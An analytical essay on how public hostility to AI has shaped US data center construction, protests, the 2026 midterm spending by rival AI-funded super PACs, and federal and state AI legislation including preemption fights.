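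That could be the first sign that opposition is slowing the industry, but the summer total was still 55% higher than a year earlier. In October, developers started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record. Three very large projects made up over a third of that, so monthly starts can rise or fall a lot for reasons unrelated to protest. The United States now has 58 gigawatts under construction, compared with 65 gigawatts already operating.

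New bans usually have little effect on data centers that have final approval or are under construction. The doctrine of vested rights often lets their developers continue under the old rules, though the details differ by state. Bans therefore mostly affect data centers that would have opened a few years later, and the bans' effect on total capacity may not be visible yet.

Developers can also go to court. After a local vote against a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, the developer sued and the township settled. Construction began weeks after the vote. The campus, for Oracle and OpenAI, was one of the three large projects that added to October's total. Legal costs that are minor for a company building on this scale can seriously threaten a small township.

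Relocation probably limits the effect even more. Lichtenberg writes that companies see a refused permit as "a routing problem, not a stop sign". They had plenty of alternatives at first. Wood Mackenzie (2026), an energy research firm, found that disclosed plans for American data centers grew from 93 to 241 gigawatts during 2025, and only a third of that capacity was under active development. Canceling a project has no effect if its developer would never have built it.

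Moving becomes harder if whole states impose moratoria. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the country's planned expansion, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. Cleanview found that 41% of planned capacity is in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause.

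These figures describe capacity at risk of delay. If one-year pauses covered 45% of planned capacity and developers moved a third of that capacity to other states, about 30% of the planned total would start a year late and none would be lost. Permanent bans in the same states would do much more damage, but most governors have promised only a pause.

The largest companies have continued to raise their spending. In May the credit-rating agency Moody's expected six of them to invest $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. By October, Heatmap reported that the largest companies were likely to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. Moody's considered chip shortages a more urgent constraint than local opposition. Still, the three biggest companies had signed $379 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and these leases depend on specific buildings opening on time.

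Opposition has had a clearer effect on the terms that companies offer. Google has said it will stop asking local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and Amazon has promised to disclose more about its water use. Days before the election, President Trump called on companies to pay a "dividend" to towns that accept a data center. If towns accept such payments, some of the present opposition may have been an attempt to get better terms.

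### AI systems that governments withdrew

Public protest has also ended some uses of AI and related software. In 2020, the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced them with a statistical formula that adjusted teachers' assessments according to each school's past results. The formula lowered about 39% of teachers' grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. A strong student at a school with weak past results could lose her place, while small classes, which are more common in private schools, mostly kept their teachers' grades.

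Students demonstrated outside the education ministry, and the government abandoned the grading formula four days after publishing the results. Few protests against technology have succeeded so quickly. Thousands of families could see exactly how the formula had lowered their children's grades, a single minister could reverse the decision, and the teachers' grades were ready to use instead. No company stood to lose a market, so the case is a poor test of whether public hostility can defeat AI companies.

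South Korea's AI textbooks are a better test because publishers had invested heavily in them. The books adjusted exercises to each pupil, and the government had planned to make them compulsory from March 2025. Parents and teachers objected to more screen time and a rushed introduction, and more than 50,000 people signed a petition for a delay. The government made the books voluntary for the first year. In August 2025 the National Assembly legally reclassified them from textbooks to supplementary material, and many schools dropped them. But the program had been President Yoon Suk Yeol's policy. The Constitutional Court had removed him from office in April, and his opponents, who controlled the Assembly, might have ended the program without much pressure from parents.

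Limits on police use of face recognition have been less durable. San Francisco banned city agencies from using it in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed, many of them during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in 2020. Amazon stopped selling its face-recognition software to the police that June and later extended the halt indefinitely. Then violent crime rose and attention faded. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia lifted its near-total ban on local police use after a year.

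Even where a ban remains, it can be hard to enforce. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run face searches for them. A year later it found that New Orleans officers had received live alerts from a private camera network, although the city's rules restricted such use. These rules are harder for residents to monitor than a block on a data center, because they can see construction but cannot easily find out which software a detective used.

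### Groups that want to stop AI development

Data centers draw far bigger protests than the development of AI models does. Over one weekend in July 2026, people held 142 protests against data centers in 42 states. Data Center Watch counted 396 opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). The number then barely grew, to 843 in the next count.

PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. Its American leader spoke at a protest called Stop the AI Race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. One demand was that chief executives commit to pausing if every other company did the same. There is no good evidence that such protests have stopped a company from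 developing or releasing a model.

Campaigners disagree about whether to ally with people who are angry about jobs, children's safety or data centers. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will act on AI anyway and that organized groups will decide what the law contains. He thinks worries about jobs and data centers will bring hundreds of people to a protest, but warnings of extinction won't. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a broad movement would drop extinction risk from its demands and damage the credibility of the experts who warn about it.

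The data center campaigns give both of them some support. The campaigns have the large numbers of supporters that McCoy wants, but a company that loses a site in Ohio can train the same model in another state. Someone who fears the model itself has gained little unless those supporters also want limits on models.

### Does violence help or harm a movement?

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He reportedly had a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Within two days, police arrested two more people over a shooting at Altman's house and released them while the investigation continued. They had no reported connection with the first suspect.

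The first suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online forum over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many people praised the attack on social media, but jokes on Instagram are poor evidence of support for arson.

Vandals have also attacked AI products. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned a Waymo driverless taxi. The company kept operating in the city and has since expanded to many other cities.

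Research on other movements gives some reason to think that violence backfires. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points toward the Democrats in presidential elections. He estimated the effect of violent protests in 1968 using rainfall, which keeps people off the streets regardless of their politics. He found that the violence moved white voters 1.5% to 7.9% toward the Republicans, probably enough to elect Richard Nixon.

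Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found evidence of the opposite effect in *Can Violent Protest Change Local Policy Support?* (2019), which compares votes on local ballot measures before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot. Support for spending on public schools rose among both Black and white voters. Both studies concern large uprisings over racial injustice, so neither is closely comparable to one man's attack on a company executive.

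Extremists might also make moderates look more reasonable, which sociologists call a positive radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They asked people to read about animal-rights or climate movements with a moderate group and a second group whose tactics and aims varied. When the second group used radical tactics, support for the moderates rose because they seemed less radical by comparison. Radical aims without radical tactics had no such effect.

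In those experiments, readers could easily tell the two groups apart. PauseAI can't count on readers to do so after news reports linked the suspect to its forum. Opponents of AI also have less to gain from the contrast than most movements do, since majorities already support regulation and oppose local data centers.

The attacks on Altman's home don't seem to have changed opinions of AI much. Annenberg's two surveys, one before the attacks and one after, found similar expectations of AI, although other events between the surveys could have hidden an effect.

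Violence might still affect what officials decide. The machine breakers of 1830 won a delay partly because many magistrates sympathized with them. Council members who fear for their families might refuse the next data center, but they might also hold fewer open meetings, where opponents have won most often.

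## Did AI money or hostile voters prevail in the 2026 US elections?

Opponents of a data center can pressure a local council by showing up at its meetings, but to influence Congress they mostly have to win elections. In 2026 they had to compete with two rival networks of AI donors, which spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional races, one to keep regulation light and the other to make it stricter.

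### Where the money came from

Leading the Future, a super PAC started in August 2025, has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced most of its spending to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. The network wants a single federal framework for AI. According to Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a project that tracks political spending, that framework would override stronger state rules.

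Public First launched a few months later to oppose it. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Its parent body, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It passes money to super PACs including Jobs and Democracy, which backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which backs Republicans. The network supports transparency rules for leading developers, limits on chip exports and the states' right to pass their own AI laws, according to HR NEWS (2026).

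Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has given Public First Action $40 million, half of the $80 million reported in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited anyone from using its money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million of his own money.

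Public First may have kept to Anthropic's condition. Together, the groups that wanted stronger safeguards had spent $39 million by October 20, according to CNBC's count of Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, summarized in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Public First Action's other donors had given about that much. But if Anthropic pays for staff, research and lobbying, the other donors' money is free for campaign ads. The gift therefore probably increased the network's election spending, even if none of Anthropic's money paid for an ad.

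The networks' own totals are higher than the FEC counts. Public First claims it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). CNBC found about $34 million for Leading the Future. The FEC count leaves out the last two weeks of the campaign, and the higher totals may include spending that didn't name a candidate.

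### How to frighten a legislator

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two share a strategist. In 2024 Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had often criticized the industry, and Brown lost. The spending was also a warning to every other legislator who might cross the industry, and it cost much less than campaigning against each of them. Fairshake also gave generously to friendly candidates in both parties.

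Such a threat works best on an issue that few voters care about. By siding with the companies, the legislator would lose 0.8 points of her margin if 2% of voters chose a candidate on AI, and 8 points if 20% did. Suppose she thinks that opposing the companies carries a 50% chance of an attack that would reduce her margin by 3 points, an expected loss of 1.5 points. That would be enough to make her side with the companies if 2% of voters chose on AI, but far too little if 20% did.

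The ads that carry out the threat need not mention AI, and Koltai's analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns found that they often didn't. Leading the Future funded an ad in Utah praising the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", and one in Texas calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees did much the same. Both networks apparently thought other subjects would win more votes, even though the polls favored Public First's side on AI.

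Voters also struggled to find out who made the ads. Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed a complaint in May alleging that Think Big and American Mission sent nearly all their payments through shell companies to hide who received the money.

### The fight over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, an AI transparency law that the governor signed in December 2025. He ran in the primary for New York's 12th District, a safely Democratic House seat in Manhattan, and Leading the Future made him its first target. Its ads attacked him for working at Palantir, a controversial data company co-founded by Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors. City & State (2026) reported that the group kept running one ad after Bores sent a cease-and-desist letter calling it false.

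The table shows the main outside spending. The first two figures are FEC totals as of December 1, from Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) and *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The others come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

| Spender | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
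| Jobs and Democracy | Public First | For Bores | $15.03 million |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a crypto executive | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety | For Bores | $2.5 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | His own fortune | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

On June 23 Lasher, another assembly member, won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

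The industry could point to Bores's defeat, but AI groups that wanted stricter rules had spent about $21 million supporting him, two and a half times what Think Big spent against him. If money decided the race, Bloomberg's probably mattered more than Think Big's. Lasher had also been the favorite from the start and had the support of the governor and Jerry Nadler, who was giving up the seat.

Others think the attack helped Bores by making him famous as the industry's enemy. On the prediction market Kalshi, his chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November to 31% on the day before the vote. But Lasher's rose too, from 61% to 68%, as other candidates' chances fell. The odds suggest only that the attack didn't ruin Bores's chances.

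Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) reported on June 10 that it had spent $3.9 million supporting Bores. It spent another $11 million in the last two weeks, almost three-quarters of its total. Polls in May had already put the two men within four points of each other, and they finished four points apart. The late spending seems to have changed little, unless Bores would otherwise have lost ground.

The race was also not a clear vote for or against AI companies. Leading the Future kept one critic of the industry from winning, but the winner, Lasher, was also a critic. He promised to support a national moratorium on data center construction, and in his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either AI company involved in the race.

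The attack was meant as a warning to others, but it caused problems for the people who paid for it. Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's employees objected. By early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* had recorded 21 contributions to Bores from the company's staff, worth $57,500. In October the investor Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again.

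### A quieter autumn

Both networks spent far less on the general election than on the primaries. Sledge found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries, and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. By late October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First had spent $1.1 million. Less than a third of Leading the Future's $7.4 million had gone to competitive races, and the network still held $34 million in cash.

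Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI was. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future gave a different reason: it thought its money did more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. This is plausible because most House seats are safe for one party, so the primary decides who gets them. It doesn't explain why the network kept $34 million, but that could be a reserve for 2028, when the network intends to spend again.

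The unspent money can still frighten legislators. Even after the network's bad year, few of them would want to be its next target.

### Who won in November

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These figures are better evidence of which candidates each network chose than of its influence. A donor who backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with a 30% chance would expect about 40 victories even if the donations changed no votes.

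The closer races are more informative. The table covers five in which at least one network, or a group closely linked to it, spent money in the primary or general election.

| Race | AI-linked money | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups tied to Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Montana 1st and North Carolina 1st, House | More than $500,000 from American Mission for the Republicans | Democrats in both |
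| Florida 25th, House | $310,000 from Think Big for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat); $857,000 from Defending Our Values for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz |
| Colorado 8th, House | About $600,000 from Jobs and Democracy against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |

The Democrat won all five races. In Florida the winner was backed by the network that wants light regulation, and in Colorado by the side that wants strict rules. Party explains these results better than either network's money or the candidates' positions on AI do.

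South Carolina was the biggest surprise. Donald Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024, and it had not elected a Democratic senator since 1998. Andrews led 50.6% to 47.2% with 93% of ballots counted, according to IBTimes UK's *Democrat Annie Andrews Crushes Trump's Senate Pick Darline Graham* (2026). Republican groups reportedly spent $27 million there, so the AI-linked money was less than a fifth of the total.

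Graham had other problems. The governor had appointed her in July after her brother, Senator Lindsey Graham, died, and she had never held elected office. In a debate she admitted that she was "not that informed on national security". *SC elects first Democrat to US Senate in 28 years* (Wilson and Adcox, 2026) describes a feud among Republicans in which supporters of Graham's defeated rival urged people to write in his name. Andrews campaigned on health care, the cost of living and ending the war in Iran. She also had a wide-ranging technology agenda, including stronger protection for children online and phone-free schools.

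In Ohio, data centers were a central issue. Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had taught politicians to fear industry money, ran for the Senate again and promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd". His opponent, Senator Jon Husted, had voted for tax breaks for data center developers, and the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had warned that the issue was hurting him. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) reports that crypto groups spent $64 million to stop Brown, more than they spent against him in 2024. Brown won by 49.7% to 45.5%.

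Two Texas Republicans turned against data centers and still lost. Governor Greg Abbott had promised to make the state the "epicenter of AI development", but as opposition grew he announced that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Some permits still went through, and his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". She promised a moratorium and won. In the Senate race, Ken Paxton lost to James Talarico by 12 points, although Elon Musk had spent an estimated $212 million supporting Paxton, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026).

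### Did hostility to AI decide these races?

Many of the winners think hostile voters prevailed. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the industry "kryptonite for a campaign". The winners most often cite the NBC exit poll, in which 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a major factor.

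The 56% total is hard to interpret. Like other poll questions that name an issue, NBC's probably made the issue look more important than it was. The question also combined two subjects, so voters worried about electricity bills and voters worried about jobs could give the same answer. And a lifelong Democrat might sincerely call data centers crucial even though he would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

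Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher among voters' concerns. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a separate exit poll, in which most people who opposed a local data center voted Democratic. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they voted overwhelmingly for Republicans, so party mattered more to them, at least.

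The August survey of 1,000 adults used in an article for The Conversation gives slightly better evidence. Among opponents of data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican, according to Talking Points Memo, which republished the article. Democrats are more likely to oppose data centers, which explains some of that gap. If the sample had equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and independents, and everyone in a party planned to vote for it, Democrats would lead by about 12 points among opponents before counting the independents.

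The researchers controlled for partisanship, ideology and demographics, and still found a link between opposing data centers and planning to vote Democratic. The article doesn't report how strong the link is. Opposition to data centers could have led people to favor Democrats, or people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted that candidate's view of data centers. A survey taken once can't distinguish between these explanations.

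The margins show roughly how many votes the issue would have had to move. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters opposed a data center in their community, so opponents outnumbered supporters by at least 52 points. Suppose this gap held in each state, that people who voted based on the issue would otherwise have split evenly, and that they saw a clear difference between the candidates. The issue would then have decided the race in South Carolina if about 7% of voters chose based on it (3.4 ÷ 52), in Ohio if 8% did, and in the Texas Senate race if 23% did. So it is quite possible that Husted lost his seat because of data centers. It is much less likely that Paxton lost because of them, especially since he had changed his position.

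Republicans would have had a bad year anyway. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except those of 1998 and 2002, and in 2026 it also faced an unpopular war and high fuel prices. Democrats won Senate seats from Maine to Kansas. Compared with Trump's 2024 margins, South Carolina moved about 21 points toward the Democrats and Ohio about 15, although Brown in Ohio seems to have emphasized data centers far more than Andrews did in South Carolina. If data centers had driven the swing, Ohio would probably have moved more, but the candidates differed too much for the comparison to be conclusive.

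Hostility to AI may still have been part of the national swing. A Republican lobbyist told Miller and colleagues that her party's calls to beat China "did not resonate at all" where they needed to. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned against data centers with otherwise similar Democrats who didn't.

The swing did not contribute to the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California. He lost his seat after Guardrails Alliance, a new group that opposes the AI industry's super PACs, campaigned against him, but one case isn't enough to show that he lost because of the group's money or AI.

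Politicians' actions before election day are stronger evidence of the public's influence. Abbott and Paxton changed their positions while they still needed votes. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship, but he came out in favor of state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed. Many politicians now believe, rightly or wrongly, that voters will punish support for AI companies, and they act on that belief.

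Money can still help the companies after a defeat like this. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few dozen sympathetic legislators may therefore be enough for the network to block a bill, even without a majority.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The voters' side had corporate money too, so it may have resembled the alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, which he had noticed behind many regulations. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, wanted the same law because it closed their competitors for a day. The two groups didn't have to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers could quietly help pay for the politicians' campaigns.

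On this theory, people who fear AI are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger. Safety rules often have fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $10 million can't afford them. Limits on chip exports hold back Chinese rivals. A reputation for caution may also help Anthropic win customers and investors. HR NEWS notes that the company is preparing an enormous stock-market debut. Citation Needed reports that critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business. Leading the Future made a version of this charge against Bores in ads attacking his support from rival super PACs.

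The details fit the theory less well. The RAISE Act applies to the largest developers, so it imposes costs on Anthropic and spares most start-ups. Bores also proposed mandatory independent testing and a tax on AI use and on shares in the leading AI companies, which would have cost Anthropic a great deal. A company seeking protection from competitors could have found a candidate whose proposals would cost it less. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so he did not invent his concern to help the company.

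Neither point is conclusive. Anthropic's condition means that Public First, rather than the company, chose to spend money on Bores, so his platform is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic wants. A donor can also support a candidate whose most expensive ideas have little chance of becoming law. Amodei could have been sincere in 2016 and still prefer the safety rule that suits his company best.

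Even if Anthropic acted entirely out of self-interest, that alone would not make the result capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition also requires policy to move away from the public interest, and a self-interested company can still fund a campaign for a good law. The danger lies in the details that few voters read. The bootlegger theory would look much stronger if a popular safety bill acquired a licensing scheme that only three companies could afford, or a threshold that exempted the company backing it. The same test applies to Leading the Future, which also promotes its preferred national framework as a way to protect children and create jobs.

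Anthropic's interests also differ from those of many people who dislike AI. It needs data centers as much as OpenAI does, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Lasher, who promised to support a moratorium on building data centers, won his primary without either network's support.

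## Has AI law followed public opinion?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and don't take control until January, so they have not yet changed any federal AI law. But presidents, governors and legislators had made many decisions about AI before the election, and pollsters had often asked the public about the same subjects.

The table compares 14 of these decisions with what most people and most of the industry wanted. Few pollsters ask about a particular state bill, so "stricter rules" in the second column is based on answers to general questions. In the spring of 2026, for example, 75% of adults told YouGov (2026) that AI should be more regulated, and 4% said less. The visibility ratings are rough estimates, because hardly any polls show how many people had heard of each decision.

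| Decision | What the majority wanted | What most of the industry wanted | How visible it was | Does the result bind? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's governor vetoes SB 1047, 2024 | Probably the bill | A veto | High for a state bill | No law |
| Congress passes the Take It Down Act, 2025 | Action on deepfakes | Mostly the act | High | Yes |
| Senate removes a 10-year ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | No ban | The ban | High by the time of the vote | State laws stay in force |
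| California enacts SB 53, 2025 | Stricter rules | No state law, though Anthropic supported it | Low | Yes, mostly on disclosure |
| California's governor vetoes AB 1064, 2025 | Stricter rules | A veto | Moderate | No law |
| Congress keeps a ban on state laws out of the defense bill, 2025 | No ban | The ban | Moderate | State laws stay in force |
| Trump signs Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | No ban | The order | Moderate | Only on federal agencies |
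| Utah's HB 286 fails, 2026 | Stricter rules | Fewer state rules | Low | No law |
| Colorado replaces its AI Act, May 2026 | Stricter rules | A weaker act | Low | Yes, with lighter duties |
| Connecticut enacts SB 5, 2026 | Stricter rules | A veto | Low | Yes |
| European Union delays its high-risk duties, July 2026 | Safety before innovation, at least in Germany | A delay | Low | Yes, but later |
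| Britain goes without an AI bill, 2024–2026 | Safety before innovation | Light rules | Low | No law |
| Six companies sign a White House accord, September 2026 | Mandatory rules | Voluntary promises | High | No |
| A House Democrat rewrites the FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | A federal minimum that states can exceed | One national standard | Low | Not yet law |

### Congress refuses to ban state AI laws

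Most large AI companies would rather follow one national rulebook than 50 state ones, and they have a reasonable case. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that some state laws make a company check its users' ages but restrict the personal information it could use to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

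CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. This argument is much weaker, because about $561 billion of the savings (94%) is extra tax revenue that the trade group assumes would come from faster adoption of AI.

In May 2025, the House passed a tax and spending bill by one vote. It contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause and would have voted no. According to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, Senate Republicans changed the ban into a funding condition under which states with AI laws would lose access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to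 remove the provision.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025) reports that 55% of 763 voters surveyed two weeks before the Senate vote opposed the ban and 18% supported it. Trump voters opposed it by more than 20 points. The institute had criticized the ban, but its survey question was neutral.

Public opinion probably wasn't the only reason the ban failed, though. State officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers, and the National Conference of State Legislatures called the ban "a clear overreach", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The vote count also makes the opposition among senators look stronger than it was. Ted Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, had agreed on a compromise with another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, who then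 withdrew her support. Once the ban was certain to fail, its supporters gained nothing by defending it, and Cruz voted to remove it. Still, they might have voted for it if they had thought it was popular with their voters.

The two chambers voted differently partly because the House never voted on the ban by itself. A representative who disliked the ban could vote against it only by rejecting the whole tax bill. Blackburn's amendment let senators vote on the ban separately, as a ballot measure lets voters decide a single issue. Companies that want an unpopular law therefore have good reason to get it into a bill that legislators need to pass.

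Republicans tried again in November 2025. Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put a ban on AI regulation in the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Voters opposed the plan by about 3 to 1 in the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll*. This attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

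### How firm is opposition to preemption?

Question wording affects opposition to preemption more than it affects support for regulation. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*, 70% of voters agreed that Congress should not stop states from regulating AI because this could weaken protections for children. When YouGov asked adults in spring 2026 about blocking state AI laws, without mentioning children or a ten-year period, only 40% were opposed, 31% were in favor, and 30% were unsure. Part of the difference may also be because YouGov surveyed all adults, not just voters.

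Many people don't seem to have a firm view of which government should regulate AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 52% of respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead. In the full results, only 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure. A Fox News poll offered more choices, and 28% of voters picked the technology industry itself, 26% state governments and 24% Congress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

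These answers are compatible if people want national rules but also want their state to be able to go further. In Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), an advocacy group's poll of 2,257 likely voters, 53% preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, and 34% preferred a single national standard. But Republicans preferred the single standard by 46% to 38%, even though earlier in the same survey they had supported states' right to make their own AI laws by 47% to 41%. A company that offered real federal rules in exchange for preemption might therefore win over many Republican voters.

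In the same poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported a ban on state AI laws, and 30% said they would be more likely to. Answers to prompted questions like this one are a poor forecast of how people would vote.

### What Trump could do without Congress

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in a $42.5 billion federal broadband program. An order like this lets a president help AI companies without asking legislators to vote for something unpopular.

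But a president can't repeal a state law. He can have federal lawyers sue, and a court can strike the law down if it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. Alan Butler, director of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

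In March 2026, the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law, and courts don't have to agree with it.

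None of these measures is a statute, so state AI laws stayed in force. But the measures could still discourage state legislators from passing new laws, which might bring a costly lawsuit or the loss of federal money. If legislators drop a bill for these reasons, the administration gets much of what it wanted from preemption without winning a vote or a court case.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Federal law can override state law in several ways. Suppose a federal law gives developers 15 days to report a dangerous incident, while one state allows 3 days and another allows 30.

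- If the federal law is a ceiling, both state deadlines disappear.
- If it is a floor, the 3-day deadline survives and the 30-day deadline doesn't.
- If it overrides only state laws that conflict with it, both deadlines probably survive, because a company that reports within 3 days obeys all of them.

Blackburn's own AI proposal, which she released in March 2026, was of the last kind, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026).

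In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have preempted state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Unlike the 2025 ban, it offered binding federal rules in return. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would inspect each company every six months and that fines could reach $1 million per violation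 per day.

*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, objected to the preemption clause. Leading House Democrats on AI said the draft could not even serve as a basis for discussion. Brad Carson, who also helps lead the Public First network, complained that it would turn the existing minimum standards into maximum ones. His advocacy group ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

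Whether this was a good bargain for the public depends on what states would otherwise have done. No state law in the table requires audits every six months, so the draft was stricter than current state law in that respect. But the audits would have expired with the preemption after three years, and a state that discovered a new danger before then could not have acted on it. The critics had reason to worry about this because Congress had moved slowly on AI.

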